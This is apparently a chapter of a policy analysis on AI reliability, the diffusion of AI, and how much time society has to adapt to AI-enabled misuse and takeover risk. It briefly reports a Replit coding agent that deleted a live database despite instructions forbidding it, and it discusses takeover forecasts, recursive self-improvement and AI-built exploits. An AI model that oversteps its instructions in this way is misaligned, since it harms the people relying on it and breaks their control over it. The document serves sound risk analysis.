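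By November 2026 METR had to change its test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds tasks that METR expects to take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. This weakness matters for any harmful plan that nobody can rehearse, because the planner has to judge in advance which idea will work.

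Real work is harder for agents than METR's original tasks, which are self-contained and have results a computer can check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's own researchers use agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

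Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such company data with the benchmark trend. Naam extends the trend to September 2026 and gets an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the estimate for work inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google (about 9 minutes). The exact ratios deserve little trust, because the 26.7 hours is Naam's reconstruction from a different index of AI ability, not a METR measurement, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. It is still believable that real horizons are shorter than the benchmark trend suggests. METR itself finds that agents do worse on messy tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic check. The newest models also fall short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*,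 tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### The capability-reliability gap

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "capability-reliability gap" for the difference between what an AI system can do and what it does dependably. They explain it by comparing a game-playing program with a self-driving car. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better cars drive in harder conditions and so collect better data, but this took more than two decades because each round had to be safe before the next could be bigger. Even in booking travel or serving customers, mistakes are serious enough that companies cannot simply let an agent learn by making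 them on real people.

Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton tried to measure the gap in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They used categories from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to define a reliable agent as one that gives the same result when it repeats a task, keeps working when conditions change, can predict when it is likely to be wrong, and does limited damage when it fails. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, running each model five times on every task. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made the tools fail a fifth of the time.

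One of their measures, outcome consistency, gives a task a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the probability that the agent completes it. A task that the agent always completes scores 1, and so does one that it always fails, because both outcomes are perfectly repeatable. A task it completes half the time scores 0, and one it completes 80 per cent of the time scores only 0.36.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose a lot but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the customer service tasks and hardly at all on the research tasks. Agents handled broken tools well but could still fail when someone reworded a request. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways to approach a problem. Recent models did break fewer rules, and serious violations were rare.

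Newer models are better calibrated, meaning that when they state 80 per cent confidence they are right closer to 80 per cent of the time. But on the research tasks they became no better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the latest became worse. This finding bears most on compounding errors, because an agent that cannot tell when it has failed produces silent failures, which retrying cannot fix unless something outside the agent catches them.

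The study covers two benchmarks, with one software setup for each. Its newest models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which several models have since overtaken. The study is good evidence that reliability can lag behind capability for years, but weaker evidence about how large the gap is in December 2026.

### What an attacker needs

A company that uses an agent to handle refunds needs it to work every time, but an attacker may need only one success. If an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the chance that five independent attempts all succeed is 33 per cent, and the chance that at least one does is 99.97 per cent. An agent too unreliable to handle refunds can therefore still be useful to a criminal, as long as failed attempts do the criminal little harm.

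Attacking many targets works in the same way. If an attack succeeds against 1 per cent of targets and an attacker tries it on 1,000, the attacker can expect about ten successes, and the chance of none is less than 1 in 20,000. Fraud and extortion fit this pattern well, but catastrophe often doesn't, because ten compromised companies out of 1,000 are not a breakdown of society. If an attacker needs ten particular power stations to fail on the same night, the chance of success is again (1 − e)ⁿ, and early victims may warn the others. Many targets make a catastrophe much more likely only where a single success is enough, as with a contagious pathogen, or where the targets share a weakness, so an attack that works on one works on most.

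A person can also do the steps that the agent can't. Suppose an agent always fails at two steps of a ten-step project but completes each of the other eight 80 per cent of the time. It can't finish the project alone. If someone else handles the two hard steps and the agent gets three tries at each of the others, with failures that are obvious and harmless, the project succeeds about 94 per cent of the time. Rabanser and colleagues describe a lawful version of this arrangement, in which coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a programmer acts as a "reliability backstop", reviewing their work before using it. The arrangement doesn't work for an attacker who can't do the missing steps either, or who doesn't know enough to recognise a wrong answer. Unreliability therefore holds back an ignorant attacker far more than an expert one. This is somewhat reassuring because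 experts are much rarer, but an expert with an AI assistant is still dangerous.

### Unreliable systems with authority

Unreliability sometimes hinders harm, but it can also cause it. Marcus made this case in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* in late March 2023, within weeks of GPT-4's release. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches human abilities in all areas.) Marcus thought that language models had little to do with AGI, and he was not worried, for the moment, about machines improving themselves beyond human control. His near-term worry was what he called "MAI risk", the risk from mediocre AI that makes things up but that huge numbers of people use and companies connect to many other systems. He gave the example of Adept, a start-up that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate any software tool.

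Marcus argues that the critical variable is power, which in practice often means access. A single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. Intelligence and access can vary separately, so one can't infer from a system's mediocrity how much damage it could do without knowing what it controls. That much is sound, but Marcus was less convincing on how mediocre AI might lead to mass death. He suggested that terrorists using language models and mass propaganda could cause a nuclear war or spread a pathogen worse than covid-19, but he didn't work through the steps and admitted he had no idea how likely any of it was. He still distrusts the technology, and says in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) that "you can't really align" large language models.

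The Soviet Union came close to an accident of this kind with a system that had no intelligence. On 26 September 1983 its new early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations between the two countries were very tense. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a malfunction, because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles and because ground radar had detected nothing. The satellite system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of missile engines, due to an unlucky alignment that its designers had not allowed for.

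Better equipment would only partly solve the problem, because real attacks are so rare. If a warning system raises one false alarm every ten years, and the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 in any year, there will be about a hundred false alarms for every real one. A machine authorized to respond on its own would almost certainly start a war over a false alarm before a real attack occurred.

### Would institutions hand over the decision?

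But the satellites had no authority to launch missiles. Petrov assessed their alarms and reported to the Soviet leadership, which decided whether to launch. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions generally behave this way. They and their colleagues listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used decades-old statistical methods, few used more complex ones, and none used the kind of model behind chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this to safety, since it is hard to test a complicated model for every condition in which it might be used, and they point to regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical devices. They predict that AI will continue to spread slowly wherever mistakes could do serious harm.

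The reply is persuasive. Chatbots that embarrassed their makers, such as the early version of Microsoft's Bing that behaved erratically in long conversations, mostly did so where little was at stake. The reply also explains why the capability-reliability gap should hold back lawful uses more than criminal ones, since gangs, unlike hospitals, mostly don't have to answer for their mistakes.

But institutions can avoid an unreliable tool only if they know it is unreliable. Hospitals used Epic's sepsis model for years before outsiders showed that it missed two-thirds of cases. Doctors still made the decisions, which limited the damage. Other organisations have been less careful. Rabanser and colleagues mention a New York City chatbot that advised businesses to break the law, and a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Neither was close to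 a catastrophe, but in both cases somebody had given an AI system a job it could not do safely.

Human oversight also gets weaker as the tool gets better. Petrov had reason to doubt a new system. He said later that his colleagues, all professional soldiers, would have passed the alarm on. A person who reviews an agent that is wrong once in ten decisions will stay alert. If it is wrong once in 10,000, the reviewer may soon approve everything, yet an agent that makes a million decisions a day will still make a hundred errors a day. The most dangerous period could therefore come when AI systems are no longer obviously unreliable but don't yet deserve the trust people place in them.

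Current tests would not reveal when that period ends. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Their customer-service test gives each model 130 basic runs. Even 130 independent runs without a failure would only rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate above about 2 per cent.

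## Why would society have time to adapt?

Even if AI systems become reliable enough to do great harm, society may have years to prepare, because most people usually start using a technology long after it is invented. Narayanan and Kapoor base the adaptation argument on this delay and explain its causes in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

### From invention to wide use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the language model. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of the technology as adoption grows. A delay at any stage postpones both the benefits and the harms of AI.

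Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Invention slows when researchers crowd around popular ideas, as AI researchers did during the decades when they neglected neural networks. Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, found that it is harder for new ideas to gain attention in fields that publish more papers. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't rely on this limit on invention.

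Innovation is slow because a product needs much more than a model. The software around a social network's recommendation model can have about a million lines of code. Much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, so developers can't simply train a model on it, and privacy concerns stop them from using some of the rest. Other knowledge comes only from experiments on people, such as drug trials, and societies limit how fast those can happen.

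A free product can reach everyone on the day it is released, but its users still have to change their habits and learn what can go wrong. In medicine and other areas where mistakes can do serious harm, regulators slow adoption further. Diffusion takes longest because whole organisations have to change.

The main historical example is electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, and according to the economic historian Paul David, nearly 40 years passed before electricity showed up clearly in productivity statistics. Factory owners who switched to electric power gained little until they redesigned their factories around the production line, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people. They had to discover these changes by experiment, one industry after another.

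The time electricity took to raise productivity is a good guide to how long AI might take to do the same, but a poorer guide to when the harm begins. Electrical fires and electrocutions started with the first installations, decades before the productivity gains.

### How far has AI spread?

By August 2024, 40 per cent of US adults had used generative AI, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Personal computers took three years to reach 20 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer cost far more than a chatbot, and that most of the 40 per cent used AI infrequently. The same study put AI's share of all working hours at between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent, and the resulting gain in labour productivity at between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. (Those figures imply that people got about a quarter more done in the hours when they used AI.)

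AI use has grown since. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) found that 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16 per cent used it daily. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms.

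These numbers measure somewhat different things, so they don't give a growth rate, but they fit the diffusion model fairly well. Four years after ChatGPT, about five in six US employees still don't use AI every day, and the industries furthest ahead are those whose work was already done on computers. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan told machine-learning researchers that their own community was the first to face the question of how to adapt.

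### Releasing systems in steps

OpenAI makes a related argument for what it calls iterative deployment. The company releases a series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, and learns from how people use and abuse each one. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that a gradual transition, unlike a single sudden release of a very powerful system, lets people and governments see what is happening, adjust the economy and write rules while the stakes are still fairly low. It also lets society and the technology shape each other.

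The delay Narayanan and Kapoor describe comes from users, and nobody has to plan it. OpenAI's version depends on developers choosing to take small steps and leave enough time between them. Competition works against both the small steps and the time between them. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind is now launching models on a faster schedule, partly because AI helps build them.

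Iterative deployment also lets society learn only from the systems that companies release. In November OpenAI published a graph of its progress that included an unreleased model well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, its best public one. Attackers learn from releases too. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

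### Attackers can skip the slow stages

The diffusion model describes how organisations come to use a technology for legitimate purposes. A hospital that wants an AI system has to choose a supplier, satisfy regulators, connect the system to its records and retrain its staff. A criminal who wants to use AI to break into that hospital can skip these steps and, if a suitable AI model is available, start using it the same afternoon.

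The speed of diffusion is also a poor guide to when misuse will begin. Economists want to know when most firms will use a technology, because only then does the whole economy become more productive, but some kinds of attack need only one competent user. Misuse can therefore follow soon after invention, with little innovation in between, decades before lawful use of the same model peaks.

The defenders are mostly organisations, so they too adopt new technology slowly. A water company that needs new security software has to find the money, test the software and train people to use it. Slow diffusion could therefore leave society with less protection during the years in which it is supposed to adapt.

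Attackers do face some delays. They have to turn a general model into a working method, which is innovation of a sort, and a person who wants to make a pathogen still needs a laboratory, materials and practice. Habits and internal politics can slow large gangs too. These obstacles vary a lot between kinds of attack and are smallest where the whole attack happens on a computer.

Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to misuse doesn't depend on slow diffusion. They argue that developers can't reliably stop misuse inside the model, because a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the email is for marketing or fraud. The main defences therefore have to be elsewhere, in email filters, browsers, operating systems and the checks that suppliers make before selling biological materials. Many of these defences already exist because human attackers made them necessary.

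This is a reasonable answer, but it changes the argument. Society now has to improve those defences during the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at a leading developer and its wide availability. That buffer is much shorter than the decades AI takes to transform the economy, which the argument originally relied on.

### The reply from the AI 2027 authors

The best-known response, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, came in the summer of 2025 from AI Futures, the team behind *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, and his colleagues argue that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones set the pace of adoption. Days before they began writing, Elon Musk's company xAI had changed its chatbot Grok on X, and Grok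 started calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI briefly took Grok down and then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

They also argue that chatbots spread without any institution deciding to adopt them. A hospital has to buy a sepsis tool, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT. They cite a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used it for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. These figures count anyone who uses AI at all, so Narayanan and Kapoor's point about infrequent use applies. Alexander and his colleagues answer that hours of use are a poor measure of importance. They mention the suspicion, denied by the government, that White House staff took the formula for the 2025 tariffs from a chatbot, which would have needed only one session.

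Their most important point is that their scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, politicians and their staff, and the armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and already use their own newest models, so the usual reasons for slow diffusion barely apply to them. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis because so much of it is secret. Their model therefore applies least to AI companies and the armed forces, two of the three groups that their opponents worry about.

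Narayanan and Kapoor blame the slow progress of self-driving cars on the need for safe road testing. Alexander and his colleagues note that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months, and conclude that the cars were inefficient learners, which future systems need not be. Both sides are partly right, because a faster learner needs less practice but people still need proof that it is safe. If human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, a company needs around 300 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars do better, however quickly they learned. The need for proof restrains a company that has to satisfy a regulator, but it wouldn't restrain one using AI on its own computers.

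Narayanan and Kapoor responded to this view in their September 2025 guide, writing that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. Even with a brilliant model, researchers would have to wait for the results of a drug trial. Narayanan and Kapoor described their thesis as a very weak claim that strikes many readers as almost a tautology. It is persuasive about medicine and manufacturing, but it is a weaker response to the worry about AI companies, because few outside limits keep a company from using a new model in its own laboratory.

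### Gradual progress can still be fast

Alexander and his colleagues agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI's role in AI research will increase gradually, but point out that an exponential curve is gradual too. They compare it to Mount Everest, which is dangerous to ski down even though no point on it is much higher than the point a millimetre away.

The adaptation argument depends on AI progress being slow compared with the time institutions take to respond. Suppose a new safety law takes two years. *METR Time Horizons*, a summary of METR's revised estimates, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for the length of task that AI agents can complete, compared with an earlier estimate of seven months. While legislators worked on the law, that length would grow about 11-fold at the old rate and more than 100-fold at the new one. At the new rate, the law might deal with a kind of system that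 no longer mattered.

The adaptation argument could fail if progress accelerated smoothly but rapidly, so the exception Narayanan made in his July 2026 talk, for a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, is too narrow. He is probably right, as he said in the same talk, that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, but a system can be dangerous long before it has replaced most workers.

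### Is progress accelerating?

The most striking evidence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure how well it predicts by its loss on text that it has not seen:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ).

Here N is the number of word fragments in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the fragment that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

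Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct fragment rose from 37 to 40 per cent. Small changes in loss can accompany large changes in ability. Models with a loss below 0.8 brought major advances in mathematics and computer security, and at about 0.76 they began producing a stream of original results on open mathematical problems.

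*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall of 0.15 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate, but takes about one at the new rate.

But AI as a whole is probably not improving seven times faster. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, so the slow part of the curve misses most of OpenAI's progress in those years, which inflates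 the ratio.

OpenAI may also have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the average rate over the whole period is more informative than the rate before or after the bend. That average is roughly 0.05 a year on Cotra and Denain's slopes, about twice the old rate and a third of the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

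Broader measures don't show the same bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and METR's index both stay on trend when the loss departs from its own. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

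These indices had accelerated earlier. Epoch AI found that three of four measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. The exception was a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic have recently grown 1.9 times as fast as the past trend. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. The two companies may have had the same one-off gain from reasoning models at different times, which would mean that AI was not yet speeding up its own development.

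Outsiders can't easily determine the cause. METR had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's assessors found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet…* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed its newest model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. But in November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International describes this as AI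 helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. Both statements can be true if research is getting harder about as fast as AI makes researchers more productive.

Results on real work are also mixed. In October, agents at OpenAI finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, double the share in March. But Naam finds that the length of task those agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* predicted.

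This evidence suggests that the pace of progress has roughly doubled since 2024. It doesn't show a runaway process, though the early stages of one might look much the same.

Paul Christiano, who led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He was speaking personally to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, and put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. These numbers are one expert's judgment, and nobody can check them against a record of similar events. But the scenario behind them avoids most of the delays in the diffusion model, because the dangerous systems would be doing AI research inside the companies that made them before the public had any experience of them. Christiano also fears that if a company paused, thieves could steal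 its models or methods and carry on without it.

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, put the question to Kokotajlo and the more sceptical researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo thinks that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will more likely than not produce AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil puts the chance at about 20 per cent, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise present slow change as their median outcome and give no probabilities for the alternatives. Even if they are right about the median, there could still be a one-in-five chance of a much faster change that would give society little time to prepare.

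## How would adaptation work, and how long do defenders get?

Several things have to happen before a dangerous AI capability hurts anyone, and society can intervene before each of them. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divide the path into five steps:

1. Development: somebody creates the capability.
2. Diffusion: people can get hold of it, whether or not they use it yet.
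3. Use: somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm, on purpose or by accident.
4. Initial harm: the use leads to a first damaging event.
5. Impact: that event leads to deaths, financial losses or damage to national security.

The running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message tailored to one person. The criminal uses AI to write these messages to staff at an arms manufacturer (use), gets into the company's systems (initial harm) and sells the information found there to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to defeat it (impact).

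Some policies act on the first two steps. A developer can train its model to refuse certain requests, for instance, or release it only to selected customers. Adaptation takes those steps as given and acts on the later ones, in three ways:

- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly. The manufacturer can keep its staff's contact details private, and a government can deter criminals with a credible threat of punishment.
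- Defence makes an attack less likely to succeed. The manufacturer can train staff to spot suspicious emails and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage from an attack that has succeeded. The manufacturer can keep false documents among the real ones, so that the buyer can't trust the stolen information.

One of the paper's worked examples is a terrorist attack on critical infrastructure, in which AI helps a small group break into the systems that run a power grid or a hospital. Such a group may be more willing to attack than a government, because it has less reason to fear retaliation. States have already cut off electricity in Ukrainian cities by hacking, without AI.

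Bernardi and colleagues' examples of avoidance are international agreements to track and prosecute cyberterrorists, and better detection of intruders in infrastructure networks. Their examples of defence are operators using AI to find and repair flaws, and warning each other about attacks. Their examples of remedy are hospitals keeping backup power and cities rehearsing how to restart the grid. A backup generator works however clever the attack was, so remedies are especially useful when nobody knows what the next model will be able to do. But a generator sized for a short power cut won't help much in a blackout that lasts for months. Bernardi and colleagues don't estimate how well any of these measures would work.

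### Choosing and carrying out defences

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle. Society identifies and assesses the risks, identifies and assesses possible responses, then carries out the best ones and measures whether they work. The results inform the next assessment. They call a society resilient if it can carry out this cycle well.

The cycle can begin before any harm occurs. Two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work to protect infrastructure because they expected that AI able to find software flaws would spread. Defenders can also learn from registers of large training runs, tests before release, data on how people use a model, and incident reports.

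However, societies can be slow to respond to a danger they know about. They took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. AI may be harder to deal with because it often contributes to harm indirectly, so people may not know it was involved. Some adaptation happens by itself, as when pedestrians become more careful around cars, but speed limits and safety campaigns also helped to reduce pedestrian deaths. The adaptation argument is therefore weak if it assumes that defences will appear without anyone funding or organising them.

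### Why capabilities spread

The cost of training a model affects how many people can obtain a capability. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model. A developer spends i dollars on computing. The function f_h converts the money into a number of calculations, and f_a converts the calculations into the performance of the trained model, p:

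p = f_a(f_h(i)).

A given level of AI performance gets cheaper over time, because chips do more calculations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer calculations. More people can then afford that performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect, so the largest developers can stay ahead while everyone else catches up to the level those developers had earlier.

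The cost of training an AI system to a given level of performance can fall quickly. Training a system to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI chips doubled their performance per dollar about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, those rates cut costs by a factor of about 3.6 a year. If language models followed the same trend, a training run that cost $100 million, the top figure reported for GPT-4, would cost about $2.2 million after three years and about $175,000 after five.

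Suppose that any model above a certain level of performance can do something dangerous. A leading developer builds such a model first, then a medium-sized company, and finally a hobbyist. By the time the hobbyist does, the leading developer has much better models and may be able to use them to protect people against the weaker ones. Governments also know in advance which few companies to watch.

But the largest developers won't always be the first to develop a dangerous capability. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed only about a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-3, and similar specialised programs could be dangerous. A developer may also not notice what its model can do until the public has it. A better model doesn't always help the defender either. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic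 agents that someone designed with a weaker one.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, introduced the term "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The buffer is the time before a new capability becomes widely available, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Toner says that delaying wide availability or forecasting a dangerous capability earlier can lengthen the buffer.

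The usual way to estimate the buffer is to measure how long ago the best closed model (one whose parameters its developer keeps private) was as good as the best open-weight model is now. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a 2024 Epoch AI report put the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025. By May 2026, Epoch AI had found that the gap had averaged four months since January, which is similar to the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

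These averages may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which probably explains part of the difference.

In computer security, most estimates put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tried the open-weight GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks. On a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human expert about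 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results are better evidence of how the models compare than of what they could do to a well-defended company. In 2025 AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

The gap between open-weight and closed models has changed little since July. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3 in October. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) implies a gap of about five months, because the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters in November and Claude Mythos 5 is a closed model from June. This result matters because closed models had improved unusually fast in the spring, and in July AISI could not say whether open-weight models would match those gains.

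Anthropic gives a similar figure for one particular ability. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Claude Mythos Preview at building complete attacks on software had arrived within five months of its announcement. Barry's estimate is less alarming because a lag of six or seven months puts GLM-5.3, released in August, at the level of the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. The two comparisons may measure different skills, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about open-weight competitors.

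These figures only approximate the adaptation buffer, because they measure the time between one model's release and another's. Defenders have more time if a developer warns them before releasing a model, but less if attackers can bypass a closed model's safeguards, because attackers then don't have to wait for an open-weight version.

### What shortens the gap

Cheaper training alone would take years to bring a $100 million model within a hobbyist's budget. The gap is only months because companies that can afford to train strong models publish their parameters. Users then need only enough computing power to run the model, which is often not much. At advertised prices, AISI's longest runs cost about $85 each with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek completed fewer steps. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware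 matched the best models from a year or less before.

Distillation helps companies catch up. A developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, which saves some of the work of discovering how to produce good answers. This requires access to the stronger model's product but not to its parameters. Pilz and colleagues note that researchers who change employers also take methods with them.

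Theft could end the buffer immediately, because a thief who copies a model's parameters doesn't have to train one. Bernardi and colleagues mention the leak of Meta's Llama model, a copy of which was online within a week of Meta giving researchers access on request.

Toner also raises the possibility that someone will discover a technique that suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking. If thousands of people have already downloaded those models, defenders would get no buffer.

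### When defenders need longer than the buffer

Suppose that a capability spreads 8 months after it first appears and that defenders need 14 months to respond. They spend 4 months finding the flaws that the capability could exploit, 4 months fixing them and 6 months getting the fixes installed. The exposed period is then

response time − adaptation buffer = 14 − 8 = 6 months.

The numbers are illustrative, though 8 months is within the range of recent estimates. If the capability spread after 5 months, as the latest AISI comparison suggests, the exposed period would be 9 months. If a good forecast let defenders start 3 months early, they could shorten that period by 3 months. Delaying wide availability by 3 months would have the same effect if it didn't slow the defenders.

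AI can speed up finding and fixing flaws, but organisations would still be slow to install the fixes. If the buffer were 5 months and installation took 6, defenders would be exposed for a month even if finding and fixing the flaws took no time.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers for a while, because they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. They gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. Even defenders who find a flaw first can therefore lose some of their head start before the fix reaches users.

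Some organisations are also exposed for longer than others. If they install the fixes at a steady rate between month 8 and month 14, half are safe by month 11 and the average organisation is exposed for 3 months. An attacker who needs to disable most of a country's hospitals at once therefore has less time than one who needs a single vulnerable hospital. This is somewhat reassuring about catastrophic attacks, unless the slowest organisations run something that everyone else depends on.

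New capabilities may also arrive before defenders have dealt with earlier ones. If a dangerous capability appeared every 6 months, and each left society exposed for 6 months, society would always be exposed. Toner accepts that a strategy built on buffers might fail if AI advanced very quickly and society faced several new threats within a few years.

### Should the main defences be downstream of the model?

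Narayanan and Kapoor propose putting the main defences downstream of the model, which amounts to preferring adaptation over changes to the model itself. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they point out that writing the email is only one part of a phishing attack. The attacker also scans social media, picks out people who have revealed personal details and uses the passwords they give away. Only the attacker's software contains the whole plan, so the model can't detect it. More information about users could make detection easier, but collecting their private data would create a new target for thieves.

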